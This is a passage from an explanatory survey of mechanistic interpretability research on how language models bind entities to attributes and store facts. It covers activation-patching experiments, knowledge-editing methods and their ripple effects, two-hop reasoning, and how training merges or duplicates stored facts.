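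The same study shows that swapping a representation the model uses can still leave the answer unchanged. When the researchers replaced the vectors at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34, the answer changed to "beer" only if they also froze the vectors at the drinks. Without freezing, the new label spread to both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the model still answered "coffee".

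Patching only the address or only the pointer can fail to change the answer. In some stories, a sentence states that one character can see the other. Patching that sentence affected the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens affected it after layer 31. Neither patch worked in the layers between, but patching both together worked at every layer from 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the address and the pointer, since each patch alone changes only one of them. Testing one site at a time would have missed the information in those middle layers.

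### When the prompt changes a pairing

A prompt can also revise a pairing after stating it. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models prompts that put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then gave an instruction to swap their contents. A model should then answer "sock" when asked what Box R contains. It could update its stored pairings when it reads the instruction, or keep the original pairings and redirect the lookup when it reads the question.

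The evidence favours redirection. Patching the full stop after the instruction had a limited effect, and only for the box in the question. Patching the colon where the answer begins had a stronger effect for all three boxes in the prompt. Information about the sock reached the final token from the sock's original mention, not through an updated representation of Box R.

In Gemma 2 9B, a small group of attention heads seems to choose the address. Replacing these heads' attention patterns, which determine the tokens a head reads from, with patterns from a prompt whose answer was in the other position raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control, the patterns came from a prompt that differed only in its objects, and the logit of its new object, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The control is less informative than it looks, because the original prompt did not contain the word "egg" for the heads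 to read.

A second test more closely resembles swapping the labels on names and countries. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens. Oh and Demberg shifted the label in the query, in the keys, or in both.

| Label shifted in Gemma 2 9B | Shift in attention towards the other pair | Change in logit difference towards the other object |
|---|---|---|
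| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 |

Shifting both the keys and the query cancelled the effect on attention, as expected if attention depends on matching labels. The effect on the answer also fell but remained larger than that of a random direction. In two Llama models, shifting both still moved attention to the other pair, and the keys had much more influence than the query. The labels may therefore work differently in different model families, even where the overall procedure is similar.

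### Three routes to the same answer

Prompts with only two or three pairs may not reveal everything a model uses to find an answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models do this in three ways: by the answer's position in the list, by the partner named in the question (the lexical mechanism), and by a direct pointer to the answer's own token (the reflexive mechanism).

In the earlier example, a patch from the second prompt into the first should produce "jam" if the model retrieves the answer by position, "ale" if it uses the partner's name, and "pie" if it follows a direct pointer. To distinguish a pointer to "pie" from a copy of the word, the researchers used second prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the first. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had no target in the first prompt. Patching one layer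 later did, so the vector must have held a pointer before it held the word.

The influence of the three routes depended on where the relevant pair was in the list. In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 entity groups, position was almost the only influence on the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from places near the specified position, so the model seemed to represent position only approximately.

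Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the routes in a formula for the logit of the answer from group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three routes select. Position contributes a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and the curve is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The other two routes add support only to $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively.

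The formula, fitted to the model's behaviour under patching, averaged 0.95 on held-out combinations, on a scale where 1 means its probabilities are identical to the model's. A version that used only exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all the groups as equally likely. Adding the other two routes but keeping position exact gave about 0.85, so part of the improvement came from allowing position to be imprecise.

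In the fit, how much each of the other routes matters also depends on which entity the question asks for. When it asked for the last entity in its group, removing the partner route lowered the score to 0.75, while removing the direct pointer lowered it only to 0.92. When it asked for the first entity, removing the partner route made almost no difference, but removing the pointer lowered the score to 0.69. The difference arises because attention carries information only forward through the text. In "Tim loves tea", information about Tim can reach "tea", but information about tea can't reach "Tim", so the model needs some other way to find the name when asked "Who loves tea?"

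When they varied the list from 3 to 20 groups, position remained reliable at both ends but became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. This may explain why studies with two or three pairs found that position was enough. It probably also explains why swapping labels in Feng and Steinhardt's two-pair prompts changed the answers so completely. Their averaged vectors would have carried the order of the pairs but little about any particular name.

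When filler text was added, the three routes worked much as before up to about ten times the original number of tokens. Beyond that, the partner route weakened and position became less precise. By 10,000 tokens of filler, position carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also found that, in seven models, a pair's position alone distinguished errors from correct answers with a score of 0.59 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a measure of how much the entities' vectors overlapped raised the score by less than 0.005. They caution that accuracy alone can't show whether a model has lost the information or failed to find it, since either would produce the same number of mistakes. Interventions can help distinguish these cases.

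In an ordinary prompt, all three routes lead to the same item. A swap taken from an ordinary prompt about another entity is therefore likely to change all three together, and the answer will change just as it would if there were only one variable. Experimenters can tell how many routes there are only by using prompts in which the routes lead to different items.

### The same trait on two characters' tokens

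The vector at one token can also hold information about more than one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined this in *Slot Machines*, using Qwen3-32B and 10,000 lists of eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. The researchers recorded the activation in layer 45 of 64 at the end of every sentence.

Bogdan and Lindsey then trained a probe made of four linear classifiers. Each classifier could learn its own set of directions for the same 15 traits, and a router set how much weight each one received for a given character at a given token. Although the researchers did not assign roles to the classifiers, one specialised in the character the text was currently describing and another in the character described just before. The researchers call these representations the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

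The probe recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply for characters further back, except for the first in the list. Averaged over all characters and tokens, the probe scored 29.7 per cent with one classifier, 47.0 with two and 56.3 with four. The large gain from the second classifier suggests that the current-character and previous-character slots are distinct. The two classifiers' weights barely correlated ($r = 0.11$), so "this character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" have largely separate directions.

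To find out which slot the model uses, the researchers switched to short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is funny. Bob is cool." They asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall. The correct answer was "no". They then patched in activations from a list where Alice was tall. Patching Alice's tokens changed the model's answer to "yes". Patching Bob's tokens, from which a probe should be able to read that the previous character was tall, had almost no effect.

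This is strong evidence that the model does not use the prior-entity slot to answer the question. Any usable trace of a tall character should have made "yes" more likely, even if other tokens outweighed it. The test can't rule out a backup that the model uses only when the trait is missing from Alice's tokens. Researchers could look for one by removing the trait from Alice's tokens while clamping Bob's.

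The prior-entity slot does affect other questions.

| Question | Patch at the character's own tokens | Patch at the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Answer changes | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Answer changes | No effect |
| Who came after Alice? | Answer changes | Answer shifts towards the new name |

For the last question, the list had Alice second, Bob third, and David fifth. The source list swapped Alice with the fourth character, so that David came right after Alice. Patching only Bob's and David's tokens made the model more likely to answer "David". Those tokens had the same names and traits in both lists, so their representations differed mainly in information about the characters before them. Patching the keys had a larger effect than patching the values, the vectors that a head copies once it has chosen a token.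 The model therefore seems to find Bob by matching on the information that the previous character is Alice.

In another experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey had the model report whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. When they pushed the activation at "cool" towards "the previous character is uncool", the model became more likely to report a conflict. This worked when they changed the input of the MLPs but not when they changed the keys and values, so the comparison probably happens at the second character's own tokens.

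The prior-entity slot is thus both a downstream copy, because its information comes from an earlier token, and a per-use copy, because the model uses it for only some questions. Replacing the whole activation at "cool" would change both Bob's trait and the record of Alice's trait, so a researcher might wrongly attribute any change in the answer to Bob's trait.

In some sentences, one token belongs to more than one pairing, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Asked who does what with which item, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger open models often made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even with the combined sentences. However, this test measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether they store two pairings on one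 token or spread them over several.

### How training produces labels

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to study where such mechanisms come from. In their binding task, the input was two entity–attribute pairs followed by one of the entities again, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct output was "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary and their pairings changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could not succeed by memorising pairs.

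They averaged the activations at the final token separately for prompts about the first pair and prompts about the second. They then subtracted one average and added the other, which should redirect the network to the other pair. They estimated the averages from half the entities and tested the swap on the other half, where the answer changed to the other pair's attribute in 100 per cent of cases. The averages must therefore encode something more general than the identity of particular tokens.

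The flip rate depended heavily on the training data. It was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens, but near 100 per cent with all the larger vocabularies. It also fell to 44 per cent when each token had only one role in training, either entity or attribute. This drop may partly reflect an unfamiliar test. In a related task, the researchers measured flips on prompts where tokens had swapped the roles they had in training. If they did the same here, the network may still have used labels for tokens in their usual roles.

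A multilayer perceptron with no attention also reached 100 per cent. Li and Webb conclude that these mechanisms emerge more because of varied data than because of the transformer's design.

Li and Webb's swap changes only the final token. It shows that a general signal there selects the first or second pair, but it does not show that the entity and its attribute carry matching labels. Feng and Steinhardt had more direct evidence of matching, because they changed the entity and attribute sides separately and found that the changes cancelled. Li and Webb's other analyses of the transformer identify heads that respond to which pair is relevant rather than to the particular token, but they do not establish how the multilayer perceptron solves the task.

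In the related task of completing abstract patterns, networks could perform well before they developed the general mechanism. When transformers trained with small vocabularies first solved the task, the intervention caused almost no flips, and the flip rate rose only after much more training. Two checkpoints of the same model can therefore give the same answers but respond differently to the same swap.

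The kind of training data also affects how a model binds entities. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used the patching test from *Mixing Mechanisms* to compare models trained only on text with models also trained on images. On text prompts with up to eight objects, the text-only models relied on position, while the image-trained models matched the content of the question. A finding about binding in one model may therefore not hold for a similar model with different training.

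### Telling apart a moved address, new contents and a later copy

These experiments suggest what to look for when a swap changes several answers. For example, a prompt might say that Alice lives in Paris and has a cat, while Bob lives in Rome and has a dog. The predictions below assume that the model gives everything about one person the same label, and that the researcher holds fixed anything the swap is not meant to change. The last two swaps affect only the run in which the model is asked about Alice's city.

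| What the swap changes | Alice's city | Country she lives in | Alice's pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Paris | France | Cat |
| Exchanges the labels on the two names | Rome | Italy | Dog |
| Exchanges the labels on the two cities | Rome | Italy | Cat |
| Replaces the content of "Paris" with that of "Madrid" | Madrid | Spain | Cat |
| Redirects the pointer at the end of the city question | Rome | France | Cat |
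| Replaces the retrieved answer with "Madrid" | Madrid | France | Cat |

Moving an address makes the model give answers that were already in the prompt, and if the address belongs to the person, the answers to all questions about that person change. Replacing an item's contents produces an answer from outside the prompt and changes only the answers that depend on that item. Changing a later copy affects only the questions for which the model uses that copy. If Alice's facts are copied onto Bob's tokens, for example, the model might use the copy only for questions that compare the two characters, so changing it would leave all the answers in the table the same.

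If the city and the pet changed together, that would show that the questions share an address, even though the city and the pet are stored at different tokens. Similarly, when swapping the country changes the capital, language and continent together, the questions may share only the representation that the model uses to look up those facts.

A model could use one label to find Alice's city and another to find her pet. Both labels would vary with her place in the list, so exchanging an averaged label would change both answers, as in the toy model with four readers. Feng and Steinhardt's results can't distinguish this from a single shared label, because each person in their main task had only one attribute. To test for a shared label, a researcher would have to fit the label on the city question alone and then ask about the pet.

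## Removing, editing and training in facts

Replacing a model's activation for France with its activation for China can't show how many copies of a fact the model stores, because one activation can feed several copies. To count the copies, researchers have to work on the weights. They can remove some weights, edit in a new fact, or train a model from scratch while controlling every appearance of the facts being tested.

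### Searching for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues took the first approach. Their facts covered five relations, such as countries' capitals and companies' headquarters. Their formats included open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice, picking the *wrong* option, and judging whether a statement is true. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask, a list of switches that turn individual MLP neurons and attention heads on or off. Gradient descent set the switches to minimise

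$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}.$$

- The necessity term is small when switching off the chosen components pushes the right answer down to the level of guessing.
- For the sufficiency term, they replaced "France" with meaningless tokens and pasted in the chosen components' activations from the normal run. The term is small when this brings the right answer back.
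- The specificity term penalises changes to the same fact in other formats and to other facts in the same format.
- The sparsity term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the set small.

The results for countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B are representative. Switching off a set cut accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. Pasting a set's activations into the corrupted prompt recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. All these figures come from wordings that the search had not used.

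The researchers at first didn't allow the sets for one fact to share any components, but the sets still hardly overlapped when they lifted this ban. On average, the neurons common to two formats made up about 5 per cent of the neurons in either set, compared with 0.4 per cent for random sets from the same layers. However, the low overlap is not independent evidence of separate storage, because the specificity term was still in place. If the model also had a store that every format used, removing it would damage every format, so the search would avoid it. The masks can therefore show that something in the model is particular to one fact in one format, but not that the formats share nothing else.

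### A copy of the fact or a link to it

Neurons could meet all the criteria without holding their own copy of the link between France and Paris. Suppose a shared store maps France to Paris for every question format, and some later neurons respond only when the model has retrieved "Paris" and the question calls for an answer in words. Removing these later neurons would make the model fail the open question, but not the multiple-choice item, whose answer is a number, or questions about the capitals of other countries. The neurons would also pass the sufficiency test, because their pasted activations come from a run in which the shared store had already retrieved "Paris".

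Elhelo and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the components they found must depend on both the fact and the format. Removing a general readout for one format would damage every fact in that format, and removing a shared store would damage the fact in every format, but neither happened. They add that a readout that depends on the fact already encodes which fact it serves, so they see no need to distinguish it from storage.

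This answer is adequate for a developer trying to delete a fact, who has to deal with each format either way, but it is less satisfactory for counting copies. The neurons in the example depend on the answer and the format, not on the country. A simple control would be to remove the set of neurons for France's capital and ask, in the same format, which city has the Louvre. If the model could no longer answer that either, the removed neurons would be involved in producing the word "Paris", and the link from France to Paris would be elsewhere.

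Some of the existing data could serve as this control. Several musicians in the dataset presumably play the same instrument, so the "other facts" include some with the same answer. The published scores average over all the other facts, which would hide damage to a few. Elhelo and colleagues calculated an entanglement score, which rises when a mask damages other facts or formats, or fails to damage its target. Musicians' instruments had the highest score in two of the three models. We would expect this if some of the sets were specific to "guitar" rather than to one guitarist, but there could be other reasons.

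Damage confined to one format suggests that the model uses at least some different components for different formats, since backup copies would have hidden the effect of removing one. Elhelo and colleagues stress that they did not count how many sets of components support a fact within a single format. They suggest excluding the set already found and searching again, which would reveal any backups.

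### Facts that appear in one format first

Elhelo and colleagues also tracked facts through training. If every format draws on one store, a fact learned in one format should be available in any other format the model has mastered. They tested this on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, using 230 facts and six formats. They counted a fact as known when the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 across wordings, and a format as mastered once a quarter of the facts were known in it.

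In 47.9 per cent of 1,031 combinations of fact and format, the fact had not appeared in the new format by the step expected if facts were held in a single store. The figure was 50.3 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Because of how mastery is defined, this result is weaker evidence against a single store than it seems. A format can first count as mastered when the model knows only a quarter of the facts in it. A fact the model already knew in another format then counts as a failure if it appears in this one a checkpoint later. But that delay may also occur with a single store, if the fact grows stronger gradually and reaches the threshold for an easy format before the threshold for a hard one.

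A statistical test in the same study has a similar weakness. The researchers modelled the log-probability of the right answer as the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. This sum did not fit the data at any checkpoint, and by the end of training, the interaction between fact and format explained 23 per cent of the variance. But a single store can also produce such an interaction. In the invented example below, each fact has one strength and each format has one level of difficulty. The model adds the two and converts the sum $x$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

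| | Easy format (+2) | Hard format (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact (3) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Obscure fact (0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The two facts differ in log-probability by 0.12 in the easy format and 1.81 in the hard one. The test would detect an interaction, even though only one number describes each fact.

Facts that first appeared in a format where the model writes the answer carried over to other formats on time in 40 to 90 per cent of cases. Facts that first appeared in multiple choice, or in picking the wrong option, did so in only 3 to 42 per cent. These ranges exclude transfer to the true-or-false format, because the model learned it so late. Elhelo and colleagues point out that choosing between options takes less knowledge than producing the answer. That would be true whether the model stored each fact once or several times, so the masks are better evidence of separate parameters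 than the checkpoints are.

### What happens when the model reasons in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can work around the damage. Elhelo and colleagues tested this with landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B.

| Components removed | Loss of accuracy, direct answer | Loss of accuracy, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The set for the format being tested | 20–72% | 12–30% |
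| The most damaging set from another format | At most 8% | 11–31% |

They conclude that written reasoning uses parameters that belong to other formats. For example, a model that can no longer pick the right country from a list might first write that the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt, and then match "Egypt" to an option. Reasoning of up to 200 tokens also gives a damaged component more chances to cause an error, which may explain some of the loss in the second row. Either way, a developer who has removed a fact from direct answers should check whether the model can still reach it by reasoning.

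### Editing one fact and checking its consequences

Changing a fact in the weights is another kind of substitution test. If we edit a model to say that a person is a citizen of Japan, it should also change its answer about who is the head of state of that person's country. Cohen and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects, and in 2023 they introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks facts one or two steps away from the edited one. They found that edits often failed to carry over to related questions.

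Such a failure could mean that the model stores the consequence separately, or that the edit never reached the representation from which the model derives the consequence. Shi separated these possibilities for facts taught by fine-tuning. Models that usually failed two-hop questions when the new fact was the first step gave the right answer 81 to 89 per cent of the time when it was the last step. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shi measured the activation at the end of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. Near the depth where the second step finishes using this activation, it was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before training and in only 38 per cent afterwards.

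Replacing that activation with the model's own representation of the new country raised accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Inserting a representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The facts needed for the second step were therefore intact, and the model could use them once the new country's representation was inserted.

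Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the phrase towards this representation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h(\text{phrase}) - e(\text{Japan})\rVert^2}{\lVert e(\text{Japan})\rVert^2},$$

where $e(\text{Japan})$ is the original model's activation at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". With this term, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. The original model had managed only 54 per cent on the same questions with its own facts. Putting the old country back into models trained this way made most of the answers wrong again.

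### A successful edit does not show where the fact was

Developers often choose where to edit by locating the fact. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes a single MLP weight matrix. They chose its layer because restoring activations there had recovered the most answers on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they compared how much restoring each layer's activation recovered the original answer with how well an edit at that layer installed a new one.

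Restoring activations located many of the facts outside the layers that developers usually edit, but edits worked in almost every layer tested. At layer 6, ROME achieved on average 99 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and it exceeded 96 per cent in every other layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

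Success was so close to the maximum that little variation within a layer was left to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. An edit can apparently override a fact by writing a strong new signal into the residual stream, wherever the model stored the original. Successful editing or patching therefore doesn't establish where the model stored the fact.

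### Edits that spread to unrelated facts

An edit can also change answers that have no logical connection with the edited fact. Suppose $k$ is the vector entering the edited weight matrix for one subject, and $v$ is the change in output that the edit needs to produce. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{v\,k^\top}{\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

For another subject, with input $k'$, the output then changes by

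$$\Delta W\,k' = v\,\frac{k\cdot k'}{\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

Editing a fact about one subject leaves a second subject unaffected if their input vectors are at right angles. The more similar the vectors are, the more of the edit the second subject receives, even if the two facts are unrelated. ROME adjusts for directions common across subjects, which limits this spread but doesn't eliminate it.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, used a similar quantity to predict which facts an edit would disturb. Before editing, they calculated the cosine similarity between the activations of two facts at the last token of the subject, in one middle layer. They compared this with the size of the disturbance on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models and five editing methods. The rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for a slower method based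 on gradients. They had selected the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise correlations. They call these unwanted changes "ripple effects", whereas RippleEdits mostly concerns consequences that *should* follow from an edit.

If editing a model's answer about France's capital also changed its answer about France's language, the two facts might share a stored representation, or they might only have similar activations at the edited layer. Checking whether the edit also changes unrelated facts with equally similar activations would help distinguish these explanations.

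After an edit, the model's new answers about related facts also have to be correct. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in rings, where each entity's neighbours determine many of its other relations. The model's activations took on the same ring shapes. Editing one entity's neighbour with ROME distorted the activations of many other entities, and the distortion was greater when the new neighbour was farther from the old one. The edited model gives new answers about nearby entities because the edit has damaged their representations, so changed answers alone are not evidence that a model has worked out the consequences of an edit.

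### Why two-hop questions need facts at two depths

Some duplication follows from the order of a transformer's layers. To answer when Barack's wife was born, the model first has to retrieve "Michelle" and then her year of birth. If it retrieves "Michelle" halfway through its layers, the weights that supply the year must be in later layers, because a transformer can't send an activation back to an earlier one. A direct question about Michelle could use weights in earlier layers, so the model may need to store her year of birth at both depths.

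Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, observed this in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data contained every fact, but only 95 per cent of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The model fitted this data after about 14,000 steps, but could then answer fewer than 10 per cent of new two-hop questions built from that 95 per cent. After about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to answer two-hop questions built from the remaining 5 per cent of facts.

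Patching showed that the lower layers retrieved the intermediate entity by layer 5 and the upper layers then retrieved the second fact. Training had put a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact had appeared as a second step. The other facts were stored only in the lower layers, so the model could not use them in the second step.

Wang and colleagues explain the late change by counting the entries each solution must store. With $N$ single facts and $\varphi$ two-hop questions per fact, memorising everything takes $(1+\varphi)N$ entries, while storing the facts at two depths takes at most $2N$. In one experiment $\varphi$ was 7.2, so the totals were $8.2N$ and at most $2N$. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the solution with fewer entries. As this explanation implies, the change came sooner when they increased $\varphi$ or the penalty.

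The same kind of model needed only one copy of each fact for a different task, which was to identify which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute such as age. It retrieved both facts in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. It could then also compare entities whose facts it had seen only on their own, not in comparisons. The number of copies therefore depended on whether the task needed the facts in sequence or in parallel.

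Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used substitution to find out when a model's representations of an entity merge. They trained a similar transformer and replaced its layer 5 activation for the intermediate entity with the activation for the same entity from a different fact, such as "Michelle" from a sentence about someone's sister. Early in training, the replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly, so its representation of the entity depended on the context. Later, the model usually still answered correctly after the replacement, and this change happened as the model got better at new two-hop questions.

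Although the activation was merged, the stored facts were not, and the model still failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own in training. Here the model clearly had one representation of the entity but could use facts about it at one depth and not at another. Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem by making the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that both steps used the same stored facts.

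### Early and late storage in larger models

Fine-tuning a full-sized model can also put a new fact at two depths. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught OLMo-7B two sets of invented facts. Facts in one set supplied the first step of a two-step inference. For example, after learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model had to say what language people in his city speak. Facts in the other set supplied the second step. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model had to name the mayor of the city with a certain temple.

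Fine-tuning left some of the 32 layers frozen, so the model could store the facts only in the others. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best.

| Frozen layers | Fact, when new fact comes first | Its consequence | Fact, when new fact comes second | Its consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
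| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model could state the fact perfectly with either group of layers frozen. To get the consequences right, it needed trainable early layers when the new fact came first and trainable late layers when it came second. In a model fine-tuned without freezing, the weight changes that mattered for the two kinds of consequence were also at these two depths, which suggests that freezing had not simply forced the fact into layers the model would not otherwise have used.

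This qualifies Hase and colleagues' result. Where a fact is edited matters little for getting the model to state the new fact, but it matters a great deal for what the model can do with it. Feng and colleagues recommend editing facts at every depth.

Feng and colleagues' success with new facts in the first position seems to contradict Shi, whose fine-tuned models usually failed on such questions, but the two studies used different measures. Ranking "Japanese" above a limited set of alternatives is easier than generating it as the answer. Feng and colleagues also chose learning rates at which the models generalised most reliably, and their questions combined one new fact with one that the model already knew. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed completely when the two facts came from separate fine-tuning documents, but sometimes succeeded when both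 had appeared in the same document or were in the prompt.

The order of training also matters. Feng and colleagues invented a rule under which a person's link to a city implied a link to an animal. Models trained on the facts before their implications, or on both mixed together, could later apply the rule to new people. Models trained on all the implications first did much worse. If a model has already learned a fact, training on its implication can teach the model to use the stored fact. Otherwise, the model has to memorise the implication separately.

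### When training merges copies

Researchers can use languages to study merging, because the same fact can appear in two forms that share few tokens. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained very small transformers on where and when invented people were born and died. Each dataset used two artificial languages with the same names, cities and years but different words around them. The models recalled facts almost perfectly when asked in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

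To measure how far a model had merged the languages, they compared its activations for the same fact in languages $X$ and $Y$:

$$\text{unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right].$$

A score of 1 means that two sentences about a fact are as similar across languages as within one language. The score's correlation with accuracy across languages was 0.97. This version of the score compares activations just before the answer, which may just contain the answer. A second version is more informative about how the model stores the fact. It compares gradients, the changes that each sentence would make to the weights in training, and its correlation with the same accuracy was 0.94. When the gradients are similar, learning the fact in one language adjusts much the same weights as learning it in the other.

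Two properties of the data kept models from sharing facts between languages: how well the language predicted the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, and how easily the model could recognise the language. If both are high, a model can reduce its errors early in training by sorting sentences by language, before it has learned any facts. It then learns the facts separately for each language. Adding new facts that evened out the answers between the languages improved transfer, even when no fact appeared in both. One of the models transferred years perfectly but not cities, so a single model can merge one kind of fact and duplicate another.

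Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, encoded ordinary English text in up to eight separate vocabularies, so that "France" became an unrelated token in each. This removed every surface clue that might help a model merge its representations. A 42-million-parameter model with eight vocabularies took five times as many steps to reach a given accuracy in predicting text, even though it could have shared everything it learned across the vocabularies by treating them as equivalent.

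The models could share representations between duplicate vocabularies, but training from a random start didn't produce this sharing. When matching words in the two vocabularies started with identical vectors, the penalty disappeared. A model trained on one vocabulary could also learn duplicates of it with a little more training.

Translation examples often failed to help. The models learned to translate between vocabularies almost perfectly but still learned everything else separately for each vocabulary. At the 15-million-parameter scale, the examples reduced duplication only with eight vocabularies, or with six under strong weight decay. A training objective that directly rewarded similar activations for matching texts also worked better with more vocabularies, recovering none of the lost performance with two, 26 per cent with four and over 80 per cent with six or eight.

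Eight copies are easier to merge than two, which seems odd. One possible reason, based on Wang and colleagues' counting argument, is that a second copy takes up little capacity, while seven extra copies take up capacity that the model could use for something else. Howe and Wingate do not claim to know the cause, and most of their results come from single runs of small models. But their translation result shows how a model could translate a concept between languages without sharing its facts about that concept across them.

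Researchers could also use these models to calibrate entity substitution, because they know how the duplication arose. A direction for France fitted in one vocabulary should change answers in the other if the model started with identical word vectors, but should have much less effect if the model learned the vocabularies separately.

Formats can compete as languages do. Howe and Wingate trained 35-million-parameter models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or both. A model trained on biographies alone recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts when completing a biography. Adding questions and answers, which contained no new facts, reduced this to 51.5 per cent when they used a separate vocabulary and to 18.8 per cent when they used the same one. Recall in the question format was nearly perfect in both cases. This result makes Elhelo and colleagues'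 finding of format-specific parameters easier to believe, although Howe and Wingate deliberately chose enough people to fill the models' capacity.

### Varied examples and what remains after forgetting

Training a model on many phrasings of a fact makes it better at using that fact. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised biographies almost perfectly and was then trained to answer questions about half of the people. It could not answer any questions about the other half. Restating the biographies in varied ways during the original training improved its answers about that second half.

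O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the effect in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained some models on a single repeated statement of each invented fact and others on 24 varied examples. They then asked questions that required the models to apply the facts. One fact was that a certain metal melts when it gets cold, and one question was whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen. The share of answers that contained the fact and the share that drew the right conclusion differed by 26 to 28 percentage points after repetition and 3 to 4 points after varied examples.

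More repetition did not consistently help the models apply the facts, but 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact, with no worked applications, reduced the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points. O'Neill and colleagues measured answers, not where the facts were stored, so the models may have formed either one representation that many questions could use or several that together covered the test questions.

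A model may recall a fact without being able to use it in other inferences. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such facts "inert" and calls facts "active" if they support inferences beyond their own recall in a given task. How well a linear map could read the facts from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of generalisation than recall was.

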